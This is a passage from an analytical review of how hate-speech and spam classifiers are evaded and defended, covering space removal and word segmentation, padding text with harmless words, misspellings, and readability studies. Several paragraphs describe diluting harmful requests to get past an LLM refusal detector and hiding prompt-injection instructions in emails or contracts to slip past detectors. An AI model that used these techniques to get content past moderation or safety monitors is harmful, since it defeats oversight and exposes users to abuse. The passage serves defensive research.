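Gröndahl and colleagues wrote that word-based models have no defense against removing spaces that is comparable to training on text without spaces. But a program can try to put the spaces back before the message reaches the model. This task, called word segmentation, is well studied because some languages, such as Chinese, are written without spaces.

The simplest method uses only a list of words. Given "youareanidiot", the program finds "you" at the beginning. The remaining letters could start with "are" or "area". If it chooses "area", it is left with "nidiot", which it can't divide into words, so it goes back and chooses "are". That leaves "anidiot", which divides into "an" and "idiot". With a small dictionary of everyday words, "you are an idiot" is the only way to divide the whole string.

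The 13 letters in this message have 12 gaps between them, and each gap may or may not hold a space, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to space it. The program doesn't have to try them all. Once it finds that "nidiot" can't be split into words, it can record that result and never check that string again, so the method remains fast even on long messages.

Other strings can be split in several ways. "Igothatemail" could be "I got hate mail", "I go that email", "I got hat email", "I goth ate mail" or "I goth at email". A plain dictionary gives no basis for choosing among them, and the choice matters because only the first contains the word "hate". *A First Look at Google's N-Gram Corpus* (2012) adds that an ordinary dictionary leaves out strings that people use as words, such as "bbc".

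Programs therefore use counts from real text. Norvig, in *Natural Language Corpus Data*, provides counts for about 333,000 words and 250,000 pairs of neighboring words, taken from a trillion words of web pages. Bast, Hertel and Mohamed (2020), in *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors*, describe one way to combine the two kinds of count. The program gives each word a probability that averages how common the word is in general and how often it follows the word before it:

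p(word | previous word) = ½ × (frequency of the word + frequency of the word after the previous word)

It multiplies these probabilities for each possible split and chooses the split with the highest product. The table shows this calculation for the first two readings of "igothatemail", using invented frequencies per 10,000 words. Both readings start with "I", so that word doesn't affect which one scores higher.

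| Reading | Word | In general | After the previous word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I got hate mail | got | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| | hate | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| | mail | 2 | 200 | 101 |
| I go that email | go | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| | that | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| | email | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the program used only the general frequencies, it would choose the wrong reading. "Got hate mail" would score 5 × 1 × 2 = 10, while "go that email" would score 10 × 100 × 2 = 2,000, mainly because "that" is so common. With the averages, "got hate mail" scores higher, at about 15,300 compared with 3,600, because "mail" is much more likely after "hate" than it is in general.

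Word pairs don't always determine where the spaces belong. "Theidiotsarenowhere" could mean that the idiots are nowhere or that they are now here, and both are grammatical. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that such sentences are rare, which is why readers can usually recover a message without its spaces. The ambiguity here would also make little difference to a classifier, because "idiots" appears in both readings. To classify a message correctly, the program only needs to restore the words that affect the score.

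### How well restoring spaces works

Khieu tested this defense on all seven pairs of model and data. Removing the spaces lowered the word-based models' scores to 0.00 or 0.01, as in 2018, and restoring them raised the scores to between 0.40 and 0.68, within 0.03 to 0.10 of their original values. Khieu calls these macro F1 scores, but they are probably F1 on the hate class, because a macro average would not fall to zero while a model still recognized ordinary texts. Word-based models can therefore be defended against space removal after all, as long as the program restores the spaces before it splits the text into tokens.

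The character-based models gained less. Logistic regression rose from 0.58 to 0.62, still below its starting score of 0.76, and the multilayer perceptron rose from 0.56 to 0.66, below its starting score of 0.74. Khieu doesn't explain why the same repair nearly restored the word-based models but not these. Only the character-based models were tested on Wikipedia comments, and the program may have made more mistakes on those than on tweets.

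The choice of segmentation program also made a large difference. Khieu tried several and got the best results from one that also corrected spelling, because real posts contain typos and a misspelled word isn't in the dictionary. Even without typos, splitting social media text correctly is hard. *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation* (2019) reports that the correct split of a hashtag was very often among its program's top two choices, but that ranking it first remained difficult.

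A site could treat inserted spaces the same way, by deleting every space and segmenting the message from scratch. Bast and colleagues point out that this throws away information, since most of the original spaces are usually correct. Their program goes through the letters one at a time and decides whether to put a space before each. It keeps the five best partial answers and penalizes them for each space added to or removed from the original. In "you are an id iot", the penalty would discourage the program from moving the spaces around "are", but joining "id" and "iot" would produce a much more likely word, which could outweigh the penalty.

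## Inserting and appending harmless words

Adding harmless words to a message, as in "I hate you breakfast garden music", introduces no misspellings or missing spaces for a repair program to fix. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this edit exploits a weakness of text classification itself. Hateful material makes a text hateful however much harmless material surrounds it, but a classifier's decision depends on how prevalent the hateful material is in the whole text. They conclude that enough harmless material can make any classifier label a hateful text as harmless.

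### Additions that change the meaning

The claim about presence holds when the added words are unrelated to the message. Adding a shopping list after "I hate you" doesn't make the message less hostile, provided readers can tell where it ends, as Gröndahl and colleagues assume they can.

Other additions do change the meaning. "My neighbor wrote 'I hate you' on my door" contains the same three words but reports abuse instead of committing it. Counter-speech, which argues against abuse, often has to quote it too. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" hatred based on characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. By that definition, a victim's report of a hateful remark shouldn't count as hate, even though it quotes the remark.

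A classifier has to ignore a list of pleasant words added to a text but take account of a quotation or a "not". Perspective had trouble with negation in 2017. Adding "not" to "It's stupid and wrong" lowered the toxicity score only from 89 to 83 percent, according to figures quoted in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018).

Gröndahl and colleagues suggest going back to programs that look only for hateful keywords. Added words would not fool such a program, but it would also flag a victim who quotes a neighbor's slur to report it.

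### Three ways to combine word scores

A classifier generally weighs the whole text, but the effect of added words depends on how it combines the evidence. Suppose a message has four words. One scores 8, the other three score 0, and the model adds a constant of −1 before converting the result to a final score between 0 and 1. If it averages the word scores, it gets 8/4 − 1 = 1, which converts to 0.73. Adding ten more words that score 0 changes this to 8/14 − 1 = −0.43, which converts to 0.39. The table compares averaging with two other methods.

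| Method | Original message | Ten words scoring 0 added | Ten words scoring −1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Sum | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Adding neutral words to a hateful text lowers its score if the classifier averages the words' weights, but not if it sums them. To lower a sum, the evader needs words with negative weights, which the model has learned to associate with harmless text. Neither kind of word changes the score if the classifier uses only the highest weight. A program that divides its word counts by the length of the text turns a sum into an average, so neutral words lower its score too.

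Adding enough harmless material therefore doesn't defeat every classifier. It fails against one that uses the maximum, and its effect is limited even against one that uses an average. In this example, no number of neutral words can bring the score below 0.27, the value the constant alone would give, so they would never be enough at a threshold of 0.25.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a limit to how much added harmless text can lower the score of a detector that flags harmful requests to a language model by averaging a harm score across tokens. Adding two harmless sentences got 2.5 percent of the harmful requests past the detector, and adding eight got 90 percent past. But as the researchers added more sentences, the average leveled off near 0, while ordinary harmless prompts averaged about −24. They moved the threshold to −18, where 1 percent of harmless prompts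 caused false alarms. The detector then caught every harmful request they tested, with up to 256 added sentences. Adding text chosen to score far below ordinary filler might still get requests past it.

Adding a single word can also raise a score. The swear word that Gröndahl and colleagues added to "I love you" raised Perspective's score for "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82. Most of the words in that sentence are still friendly or neutral, so the score can't have been based on which kind of word was more common. One word with a large enough weight can decide the score of a short text, as the word scoring 8 does in the example.

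### Appended words on the seven classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues took common English words from the 1,000 most frequent in a large collection of books, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". The table gives F1 on the hate class before and after they appended 10 to 50 words, either from this list or from words common in the non-hateful training texts.

| Model | Unedited | Common words | Common words, adversarial training | Non-hateful words | Non-hateful words, adversarial training |
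|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Multilayer perceptron, characters | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, words (hate speech or anything else) | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU, words (refugees and Muslims) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
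| LSTM, words (racist or sexist, or neither) | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, words (three classes) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Appending harmless words was the most effective of the six attacks on the character-based models. It lowered their scores from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.50, while no letter or spacing edit lowered either model's score below 0.54. Reading characters doesn't protect a model from this attack, because the added words are correctly spelled and contain many character sequences typical of harmless text.

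Knowing the training data helped the evader only a little against the character-based models, whose scores differed by 0.01 or 0.02 between the two word lists. It helped more against the LSTM, whose score fell to 0.27 with common words and 0.15 with non-hateful ones. The CNN+GRU network trained on the same tweets scored 0.64 and 0.50, so the model's design mattered as well as the data.

Adding words from either list hardly affected the word-based logistic regression model. It is the only model with three classes (hate speech, merely offensive, and neither), and 77 percent of the tweets in its collection are in the offensive class. Suppose it gives a hateful tweet 5 points for hate speech, 4 for offensive and −3 for neither. Pleasant words might add 6 points to "neither", but that only raises it to 3, so hate speech still has the highest score. To change the classification, the evader would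 have to add words typical of offensive tweets, and the team's lists contained few of those. The model's resistance may therefore be due more to the choice of words than to the benefits of a third class.

Adversarial training worked well on the two-class models. When common words were added, all six recovered to within 0.07 of their starting scores. When non-hateful words were added, five recovered to within 0.08, but the CNN+GRU network trained to separate hate speech from anything else remained 0.16 below its starting score. The training works because the added words now follow both hateful and ordinary texts, so they no longer help to tell the two apart. Gröndahl and colleagues suspect that it worked less well on the CNN+GRU network because hate speech makes up so little of its data that the added words still appear mostly in texts labeled as not hateful. They give the same explanation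 for why adversarial training made the three-class model's scores worse.

A list of 50 unrelated words is also conspicuous. The team's combined attack removes the spaces and adds only the word "love".

### Good word attacks on spam filters

Spammers were adding harmless words to their messages long before anyone tried this on hate speech. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, which weights each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate email. The other used a form of logistic regression. Both filters add up the weights of the words in a message and label it spam if the total is above a threshold, so a "good word" is one with a negative weight.

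Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been padding their messages with them. The most common words in news stories, books, speech and online discussions worked, but a spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get a typical blocked message through. Words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better, and with the best source of them, 112 were enough to get past the naive Bayes filter and 149 to get past the logistic regression filter.

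Those attacks rely on guesses about the filter, but a spammer who can send it test messages needs to add far fewer words. Lowd and Meek started with a message that the filter barely blocked and added one dictionary word at a time. Any word that got the message through had a negative weight. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

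| Attack | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses, no tests | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Before the attacks, the logistic regression filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could test it. It had learned larger weights, including larger negative ones, so each well-chosen word lowered a message's spam score more.

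Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. The attacks that used test messages had reduced the amount of spam blocked by naive Bayes by 63 to 87 percent, and by logistic regression by more than 99 percent. After retraining on edited spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally, or slightly more. But the new attacks used the same word lists as the retraining data, and a spammer can look for new words, so retraining works only if the filter's owner is faster than the spammers.

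*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a detector of malicious instructions in email that shows the same pattern. Repeating the words with the most negative weights, such as "please" and "minutes", reduced the share of attacks that the detector caught, but padding the attacks with random harmless email didn't. The detector is a linear model, which adds up weights as the spam filters did, so neutral words have little effect on it.

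### Scoring a text in parts

If harmless words can outweigh an insult, a classifier could score parts of the text separately and flag the whole text when any part looks abusive. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) tests this approach on spam. One filter cut each email in half, and another sorted each email's words into three groups (typical of spam, typical of legitimate email, and neutral) and scored each group. The experiment added 500 good words to half of the spam messages and compared recall before and after, with precision held at 0.9.

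| Filter | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the whole email | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Email cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Words sorted into groups | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Half of the spam had no added words, so a filter that missed every edited message would still have had a recall of about 0.5. The ordinary filter therefore missed most of the edited messages.

Cutting the email in half helps only if the good words stay together and there aren't too many of them, because a long enough block extends into both halves. When the researchers scattered good words throughout the messages, this method's recall fell to 0.506. Sorting by word type doesn't depend on position, so scattering had no additional effect on it. But when the researchers added every good word this second filter had learned to every spam message, its recall dropped to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772.

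Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and legitimate words. Adding good words then had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757, even on unedited email. Harmless words are evidence that a message is harmless, so a filter that ignores them loses accuracy.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, address the same trade-off in detectors of malicious Android apps, which attackers evade by adding harmless code. A neural network calculates many maximums, and if some have negative weights in the last step, an addition that raises one of them can still lower the final score. They therefore also restrict that step to weights that are never negative. Nothing an attacker adds can then lower the score, and none of the five attacks they tested made the detector miss an app it had previously detected. They cite an earlier detector with the same guarantee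 that lost about 13 percent of its detection rate, but report that theirs performs as well as the best ordinary detectors.

In hate speech detection, the guarantee that added words can never lower the score would also cause false positives. Adding "not" could not lower the score, and neither could adding words that show the writer is reporting an insult. The classifier would therefore wrongly flag the same counter-speech that keyword programs do. Scoring whole sentences instead of words would reduce the problem, since "not" is usually in the same sentence as the word it negates, but it would not help when one sentence quotes an insult and the next condemns it.

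A softer alternative is a weighted average that gives the highest-scoring tokens the most influence. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* uses this formula, where sₜ is the score of token t and τ sets how strongly the high scores dominate:

s = Σ wₜsₜ, with wₜ = e^(τsₜ) / Σ e^(τsᵢ)

For the four-word message in the earlier example, with τ = 1, the word scoring 8 gets a weight of 0.999 and the weighted average is 7.99. Adding ten more neutral words lowers it only to 7.97, while the plain average falls from 2 to 0.57. The paper calls the method immune to dilution, which is nearly right, since halving the weighted average in this example would take about 3,000 neutral words.

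Scoring a text in parts also increases false alarms, because each part is another chance to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 18 percent of harmless 10-sentence texts and 64 percent of harmless 50-sentence texts. A site would need a higher threshold for each part than for a whole text, and would then miss more mild abuse.

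Some developers accept that drawback. A code library from RageAgainstThePixel for OpenAI's moderation service can split long inputs into chunks and stop at the first one the service flags. The chunks can overlap so that a sentence at a boundary still appears whole in one of them.

### Length and position in newer moderators

Transformers can account for how words relate to each other, but adding harmless words still affects many of them. In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) added strongly positive words to "I hate you" and tested 14 publicly available networks. Adding nine words lowered the score of a classifier based on BERT, an early transformer, from 0.95 to 0.30, and the score of a RoBERTa-based classifier from 0.86 to 0.13. The effect varied widely, with one network's score falling below 0.5 only after 23 words and another's still above 0.5 after 252.

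Commercial services also varied in how much added words lowered their scores. Perspective's score fell from 0.90 with one added word to 0.85 with 16, which is still above Coral's default threshold of 0.8. Over the same range, the score from the "stable" version of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.64 to 0.27, and the score from the "latest" version fell from 0.95 to 0.72.

A three-word message is unusually easy to dilute with harmless words. When Berezin and colleagues attacked a collection of toxic comments, adding 50 words lowered the F1 of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, only from 0.80 to 0.79. Adding 15 positive sentences lowered it to 0.44. Adversarial training restored the F1 in both cases, but training on one kind of addition didn't fully protect against the other. The model trained on added words caught only 68 percent of toxic comments with added sentences. The model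 trained on added sentences caught 93 percent of toxic comments with added words, but only 57 percent of the comments it flagged were toxic.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, placed an ordinary sentence before or after abusive messages that each program had already flagged. The attack succeeded 41.7 percent of the time against Perspective, 24.7 percent against Baidu's service, zero against Huawei's and 4.6 percent against an academic model based on BERT. Perspective did much worse against this attack than with "I hate you", perhaps because many of these messages started closer to the threshold. Results for one blunt phrase do not reliably predict how a service handles real posts.

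Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the best current models. They gave each model a numbered list of sentences and asked which were harmful. As they added harmless sentences around a fixed number of harmful ones, the models missed more of the harmful ones and flagged more of the harmless ones. Moderating a post is easier than this task, since a model that misses some of the harmful sentences could still flag the whole post.

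The position of the harmless text also mattered, but two studies found different effects. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that Llama 3, one of the three models, recognized harmful sentences best at the beginning of the list and worst at the end, which suggests that evasion works better with the harmless text first. Berezin and colleagues found that positive words worked slightly better after the insult than before it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result gives a general rule.

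Giving the language models one sentence at a time avoided dilution but caused many false alarms. On a collection of online comments, Llama 3 caught 98 percent of the toxic sentences, but only 28 percent of the sentences it flagged were toxic. Ghorbanpour and Fraser add that this approach requires many more requests to the model and misses how sentences affect each other's meaning.

Dilution can be severe in long documents. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors of hidden instructions to AI systems, not of hate speech. The detectors flagged some instructions when they appeared alone, but as little as 2 percent of the time inside a legal contract. The researchers scored each instruction alone and inside the contract, which let them separate failures to recognize the instruction itself from failures caused by the surrounding text. Splitting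 the document and scoring smaller parts might fix the second kind of failure but won't fix the first.

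## Misspellings people write, and what readers can still understand

Adding harmless words doesn't change the insult, but editing its letters or spacing makes it harder for people to read as well as for a classifier to recognize. Someone who gets a message past the classifier gains nothing if nobody can understand it. Psychologists have measured how much some of these edits slow readers down, and computer scientists have collected altered spellings from real comments and asked people to judge them.

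### Swapped letters and digits

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested a popular internet message's claim that people can easily read words with scrambled letters if the first and last letters stay in place. The message credited Cambridge research that never happened. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. They swapped two neighboring letters in every content word of more than four letters, about 40 percent of the words.

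| Position of the swap | Example | Words read per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. In an abusive message, a reader who misses just one word may miss the insult, because programs such as TextBugger edit the words that most affect the classifier's score.

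Gröndahl and colleagues' typo program makes somewhat harsher edits than the ones the students read, because it also changes four-letter words and sometimes swaps letters that aren't next to each other. The 11 percent is therefore probably a low estimate for its typos. Moving the inner letters further from their original positions makes words much harder to read, as the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge illustrates with "Arcdocnig" for "According".

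Replacing a letter makes a word harder to read than swapping two, because the word loses one of its letters. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones doubled reading time. Dissimilar letters tripled it, or quadrupled it at the beginning of a word.

Leetspeak also replaces letters, but Gröndahl and colleagues describe it as easy to read. The best-known evidence comes from Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008). They flashed a string of characters for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice, then showed a Spanish word in ordinary letters and asked participants whether it was a real word. Participants took only 4 or 5 milliseconds longer to answer when the flashed string was the same word with digits for at least three letters than when it was the word spelled normally. Wrong letters in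 those places slowed them by 17 or 49 milliseconds.

This shows that the brain can match digits to the letters they resemble, but the participants always had the correctly spelled word in front of them when they answered. The researchers also used capital letters, which digits resemble more closely than lowercase ones. *Eye movements when reading words with $YMβOL$ and NUM83R5* (2009) tested whole sentences and found that digits slow readers down, especially at the beginning of a word, and more than letter-like symbols do. People can often work out leetspeak, but "easy to read" is too strong a description of it.

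### Collecting spellings by sound

Researchers can collect the edits people already use instead of inventing their own. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built ANTHRO, a program that extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million texts, including tweets, search queries, and comments from Wikipedia and Reddit. They found that people repeat letters, insert hyphens, replace letters with ones that sound alike, and capitalize part of a word to add a second meaning, as in "repubLIEcans".

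ANTHRO first groups words by sound, using a modified version of Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, giving similar consonants the same digit. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats a digit or symbol as the letter it resembles, and can keep the first two characters instead of one.

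Unrelated words can share a code, so the program also checks edit distance, the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. For its attacks, the team kept the first two characters and allowed a distance of one. The table shows those settings applied to "stupid".

| Candidate | Same sound code | Edit distance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| stuupid | Yes | 1 | Yes |
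| stupd | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| stuipd | Yes | 2 | No |
| stopped | Yes | 3 | No |
| stumid | No | 1 | No |

The distance limit excludes "stopped", but it also excludes "stuipd", because swapping two letters counts as two edits. Swaps inside a word are among the edits that readers handle best, so excluding them is a mistake. Ye and colleagues point out that the method also makes the opposite mistake, treating "maim" and "mam" as versions of the same word. Similar sound and spelling are only a rough guide to whether readers will understand the intended word.

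People also alter spellings for reasons other than evasion, such as emphasis. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe a larger database of more than 2 million words and spellings, which they used to search Twitter in November 2021. Of the tweets they found with the word "vaccine", 46 percent were negative, and the share rose to 61 percent when they included altered spellings. An unusual spelling can therefore itself be a sign of hostility, which a classifier could use.

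### Invented edits and real ones

Le and colleagues checked how many of the spellings that attack programs produce also appear in real comments. For Reddit, they had each program alter five common offensive words and counted a spelling as real if at least 50 different commenters had used it. For news sites, they started with more than 3,000 offensive words and searched 34 million comments.

| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
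|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% |

ANTHRO should do well on this test because it takes its spellings from real text, so the results for the other programs are more informative. About half of TextBugger's versions of five very common insults were in use on Reddit, but few of its versions of the words on the longer list appeared in news comments. A classifier's results on machine-made edits may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will handle what a website's users write. But rare spellings can still be readable. Hardly anyone types VIPER's accented letters, for example, though many are easy to recognize.

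Limiting an attack to spellings from real text made it only slightly weaker on one model and stronger on another. The team attacked BERT and RoBERTa models it had trained on three collections of abusive text. The table gives the attack success rate of each program on its own, in percent.

| Program | BERT: toxic comments | BERT: hate speech | BERT: cyberbullying | RoBERTa: toxic comments | RoBERTa: hate speech | RoBERTa: cyberbullying |
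|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 72 | 82 | 71 | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| TextBugger | 76 | 94 | 78 | 77 | 87 | 72 |
| DeepWordBug | 56 | 68 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 38 |
| VIPER | 8 | 1 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Differences in how the models prepare text explain much of this. The version of BERT used here removes accents and ignores capitals, so VIPER's accents have almost no effect on it. RoBERTa keeps both, which makes it highly vulnerable to VIPER. It also gives ANTHRO an advantage over TextBugger, because ANTHRO's collection includes spellings that differ only in their capitals. Such spellings are useful for evading detection because changing a few capitals barely affects a reader.

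### Asking people to compare two edits

To compare readability, Le and colleagues took toxic comments that both ANTHRO and TextBugger had gotten past BERT. They showed people each original with its two edited versions, and asked which edit kept the meaning better and which a human was more likely to have written. A score of 0.5 would mean no preference.

| Judges | ANTHRO keeps the meaning better | ANTHRO looks more human |
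|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Both groups clearly preferred ANTHRO, though each score is based on only about 50 comparisons. The judges explained that ANTHRO's spellings looked like real typos and kept the sound of the word, and some had seen similar ones on Reddit or YouTube. When the program could also choose from TextBugger's edits, the scores for meaning fell to 0.64 and 0.68.

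A preference for one version doesn't show whether readers would have understood either. The judges could also see the original, so they never had to work out the message themselves. Changing "garbage" to "gabrage" swaps two inner letters, the kind of change that slowed Rayner's students by only 11 percent, though Le and colleagues say it can distort the word's meaning. The misspelling may look less natural than ANTHRO's spellings without being much harder to understand.

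### One altered word per sentence

Ye and colleagues used ANTHRO's spellings to build NoisyHate, a test set of toxic comments from news sites. They trained a BERT model to find the most important word in each comment and replaced that word with an altered spelling. They changed only one word per comment because a single bad edit could lead human checkers to reject the whole comment.

Five crowd workers then compared each edited sentence with the original. They had to click on the altered word and rate, from 1 to 5, how well it could replace the original word. The team started with 2,120 sentences and dropped those where workers couldn't find the edit, which left 1,707. Of these, 1,339 (78.4 percent) qualified as good edits.

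The workers rejected more than 30 percent of the edits that shortened a word or put special characters in it, compared with 11 percent of those that used capitals to add a second meaning. Ye and colleagues suggest that missing letters make it harder to connect the altered word with the original. But the instructions also told workers to look for spellings that a person would plausibly write, so they may have rejected some edits that they understood.

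These sentences lowered Perspective's accuracy from 81 to 67 percent. Every comment in the set is toxic, so accuracy is the share that Perspective caught. At least 17 percent of the comments it originally caught therefore got past it after one edit. That is far below TextBugger's 60 percent, but nobody had searched for the spelling that would fool Perspective best, and people had already removed the worst edits. Perspective still caught more of the edited comments than the next-best model, a version of BERT that caught 55.7 percent.

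### Edits that spell-checkers miss

Ye and colleagues also tested whether four spell-checkers could restore the original words. The table shows the percentage they corrected.

| Type of edit | Google | Bing | pyspellchecker | NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (stuppppid) | 70 | 41 | 54 | 29 |
| Missing letters (stupd) | 75 | 53 | 48 | 55 |
| Special characters (st*pid) | 32 | 43 | 81 | 45 |
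| Mixed capitals (sTuPId) | 93 | 94 | 95 | 87 |
| Capitals that add a meaning (repubLIEcans) | 95 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| All | 76 | 63 | 73 | 58 |

The overall figures overstate how well the spell-checkers work. Ye and colleagues ignored capitals when they compared the results, so a program that left "sTuPId" unchanged counted as correct. On the three types that change the spelling, accuracy ranged from 29 to 81 percent, and no program was best on all three.

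Repeated letters are the clearest example of an edit that is easy for people and hard for a program. Readers immediately understand "stuppppid", but it is three edits away from "stupid", and many spell-checkers only consider words within a fixed distance. Pyspellchecker, a simple program that corrects one word at a time, did surprisingly well overall. Ye and colleagues think this is because it always returns its most likely correction, while the others leave a word unchanged when confidence is low. The test didn't measure how often this damages names or slang that need no correction.

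### How the main studies checked readability

Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* that limiting how many characters an attack may change is a poor substitute for asking people whether they can read the result, though many researchers set such a limit and assume the text will be readable. Seth's team replaced letters in common English words with similar-looking characters from more than 100 scripts and collected 30,320 judgments of their legibility. A simple model that considered only how many letters had changed, and by how much, agreed with the team's own judgments just 57 percent of the time.

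Edit distance can be misleading for the same reason. Kahu and Ahuja report an average distance of about 35 for their invisible-character edits and 4 for their typos, although a reader sees only the typos. The table compares how five of the studies checked that people could still understand the edited text.

| Study | Readers | What they did | Could they see the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | None | The team relied on earlier reading research | – |
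| Kahu and Ahuja | Classmates | Agreed as a group that the examples kept their hateful meaning | Not reported |
| Le and colleagues | Crowd workers and professional annotators | Chose the better of two edited comments | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | Five crowd workers per sentence | Rated one altered word | Yes |
| Seth and colleagues | 150 crowd workers | Chose the more legible of two altered words | No |

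Kahu and Ahuja's check is the weakest of those that involved readers. They showed examples to their class during a project presentation, and the class agreed unanimously. They don't say how many examples or students they had, and the class already knew the sentences were disguised hate speech. Seth and colleagues' test is more realistic because they hid the original, but they showed single words, without a sentence to help readers guess.

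An attack limited to legible edits can still weaken a classifier. Seth and colleagues found that their legible edits reduced the performance of Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, more than VIPER's edits did.

### What a second edit costs readers

Each further edit makes a text harder to read, and the combined difficulty can be greater than the separate effects suggest. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) tested this in French in *Reading without spaces*, a study of reading, not evasion. In seven-word sentences, they swapped neighboring consonants inside three of the words, removed all the spaces, or did both. One group of students read the sentences silently and rated their difficulty. Another read them aloud, with four seconds for each.

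| Sentence | Silent reading time | Difficulty (0 to 100) | Target words read aloud correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.9 seconds | 1 | 98.8% |
| Letters swapped | 2.1 seconds | 19 | 94.3% |
| Spaces removed | 3.2 seconds | 30 | 85.3% |
| Both | 3.5 seconds | 69 | 69.8% |

Swapping letters lowered the share of words read correctly by 4.5 percentage points, and removing spaces lowered it by 13.5. Doing both lowered it by 29 points, well above the 18 points from adding the separate effects. Mirault and colleagues explain that without spaces, readers have to recognize each word to find where it ends, and swapped letters interfere with that recognition.

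Swaps had a much smaller effect on silent reading times, adding 0.23 seconds for sentences with spaces and 0.31 seconds for those without. The reading-aloud figures also exaggerate how much people failed to understand, because the researchers counted a word as wrong if a student ran out of time or pronounced the misspelling as written. Someone reading a comment online has no four-second limit and might recover most of the message.

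An attack success rate can overstate the threat if no one tests whether readers still understand the altered messages, and the overstatement is likely to be larger for combined edits. Suppose one edit gets 60 percent of messages past a classifier and readers understand 95 percent of those, while a combination of edits gets 80 percent past but readers understand only 70 percent of those. The single edit then gets 57 percent of all messages through in readable form and the combination gets 56 percent, although the combination looks much stronger if one counts only the classifier's mistakes.

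NoisyHate gives a rough idea of how quickly the losses could grow with each added edit. If 78.4 percent of single edits are good and edits are independent, all the edits would be good in 61 percent of sentences with two altered words and 48 percent of sentences with three.

How much harder a message becomes to read depends on which edits the evader combines. Invisible characters and harmless words added at the end leave the original message as readable as it was. Gröndahl and colleagues' combined attack adds the single word "love" and removes the spaces. The added word probably makes little difference to readers, as they expected, but they acknowledge that removing the spaces makes a message noticeably harder to read.

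## What it means for combined attacks to compound

Combining edits usually makes a text harder to read, so it is worthwhile for an evader only if the combination gets past the classifier more often than the best single edit does. A stacked attack applies several kinds of edit to the same text, for example by misspelling a message and then removing its spaces. In a pooled attack, the evader chooses the most effective of several kinds of edit for each text or each word.

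### Stacking edits and choosing among them

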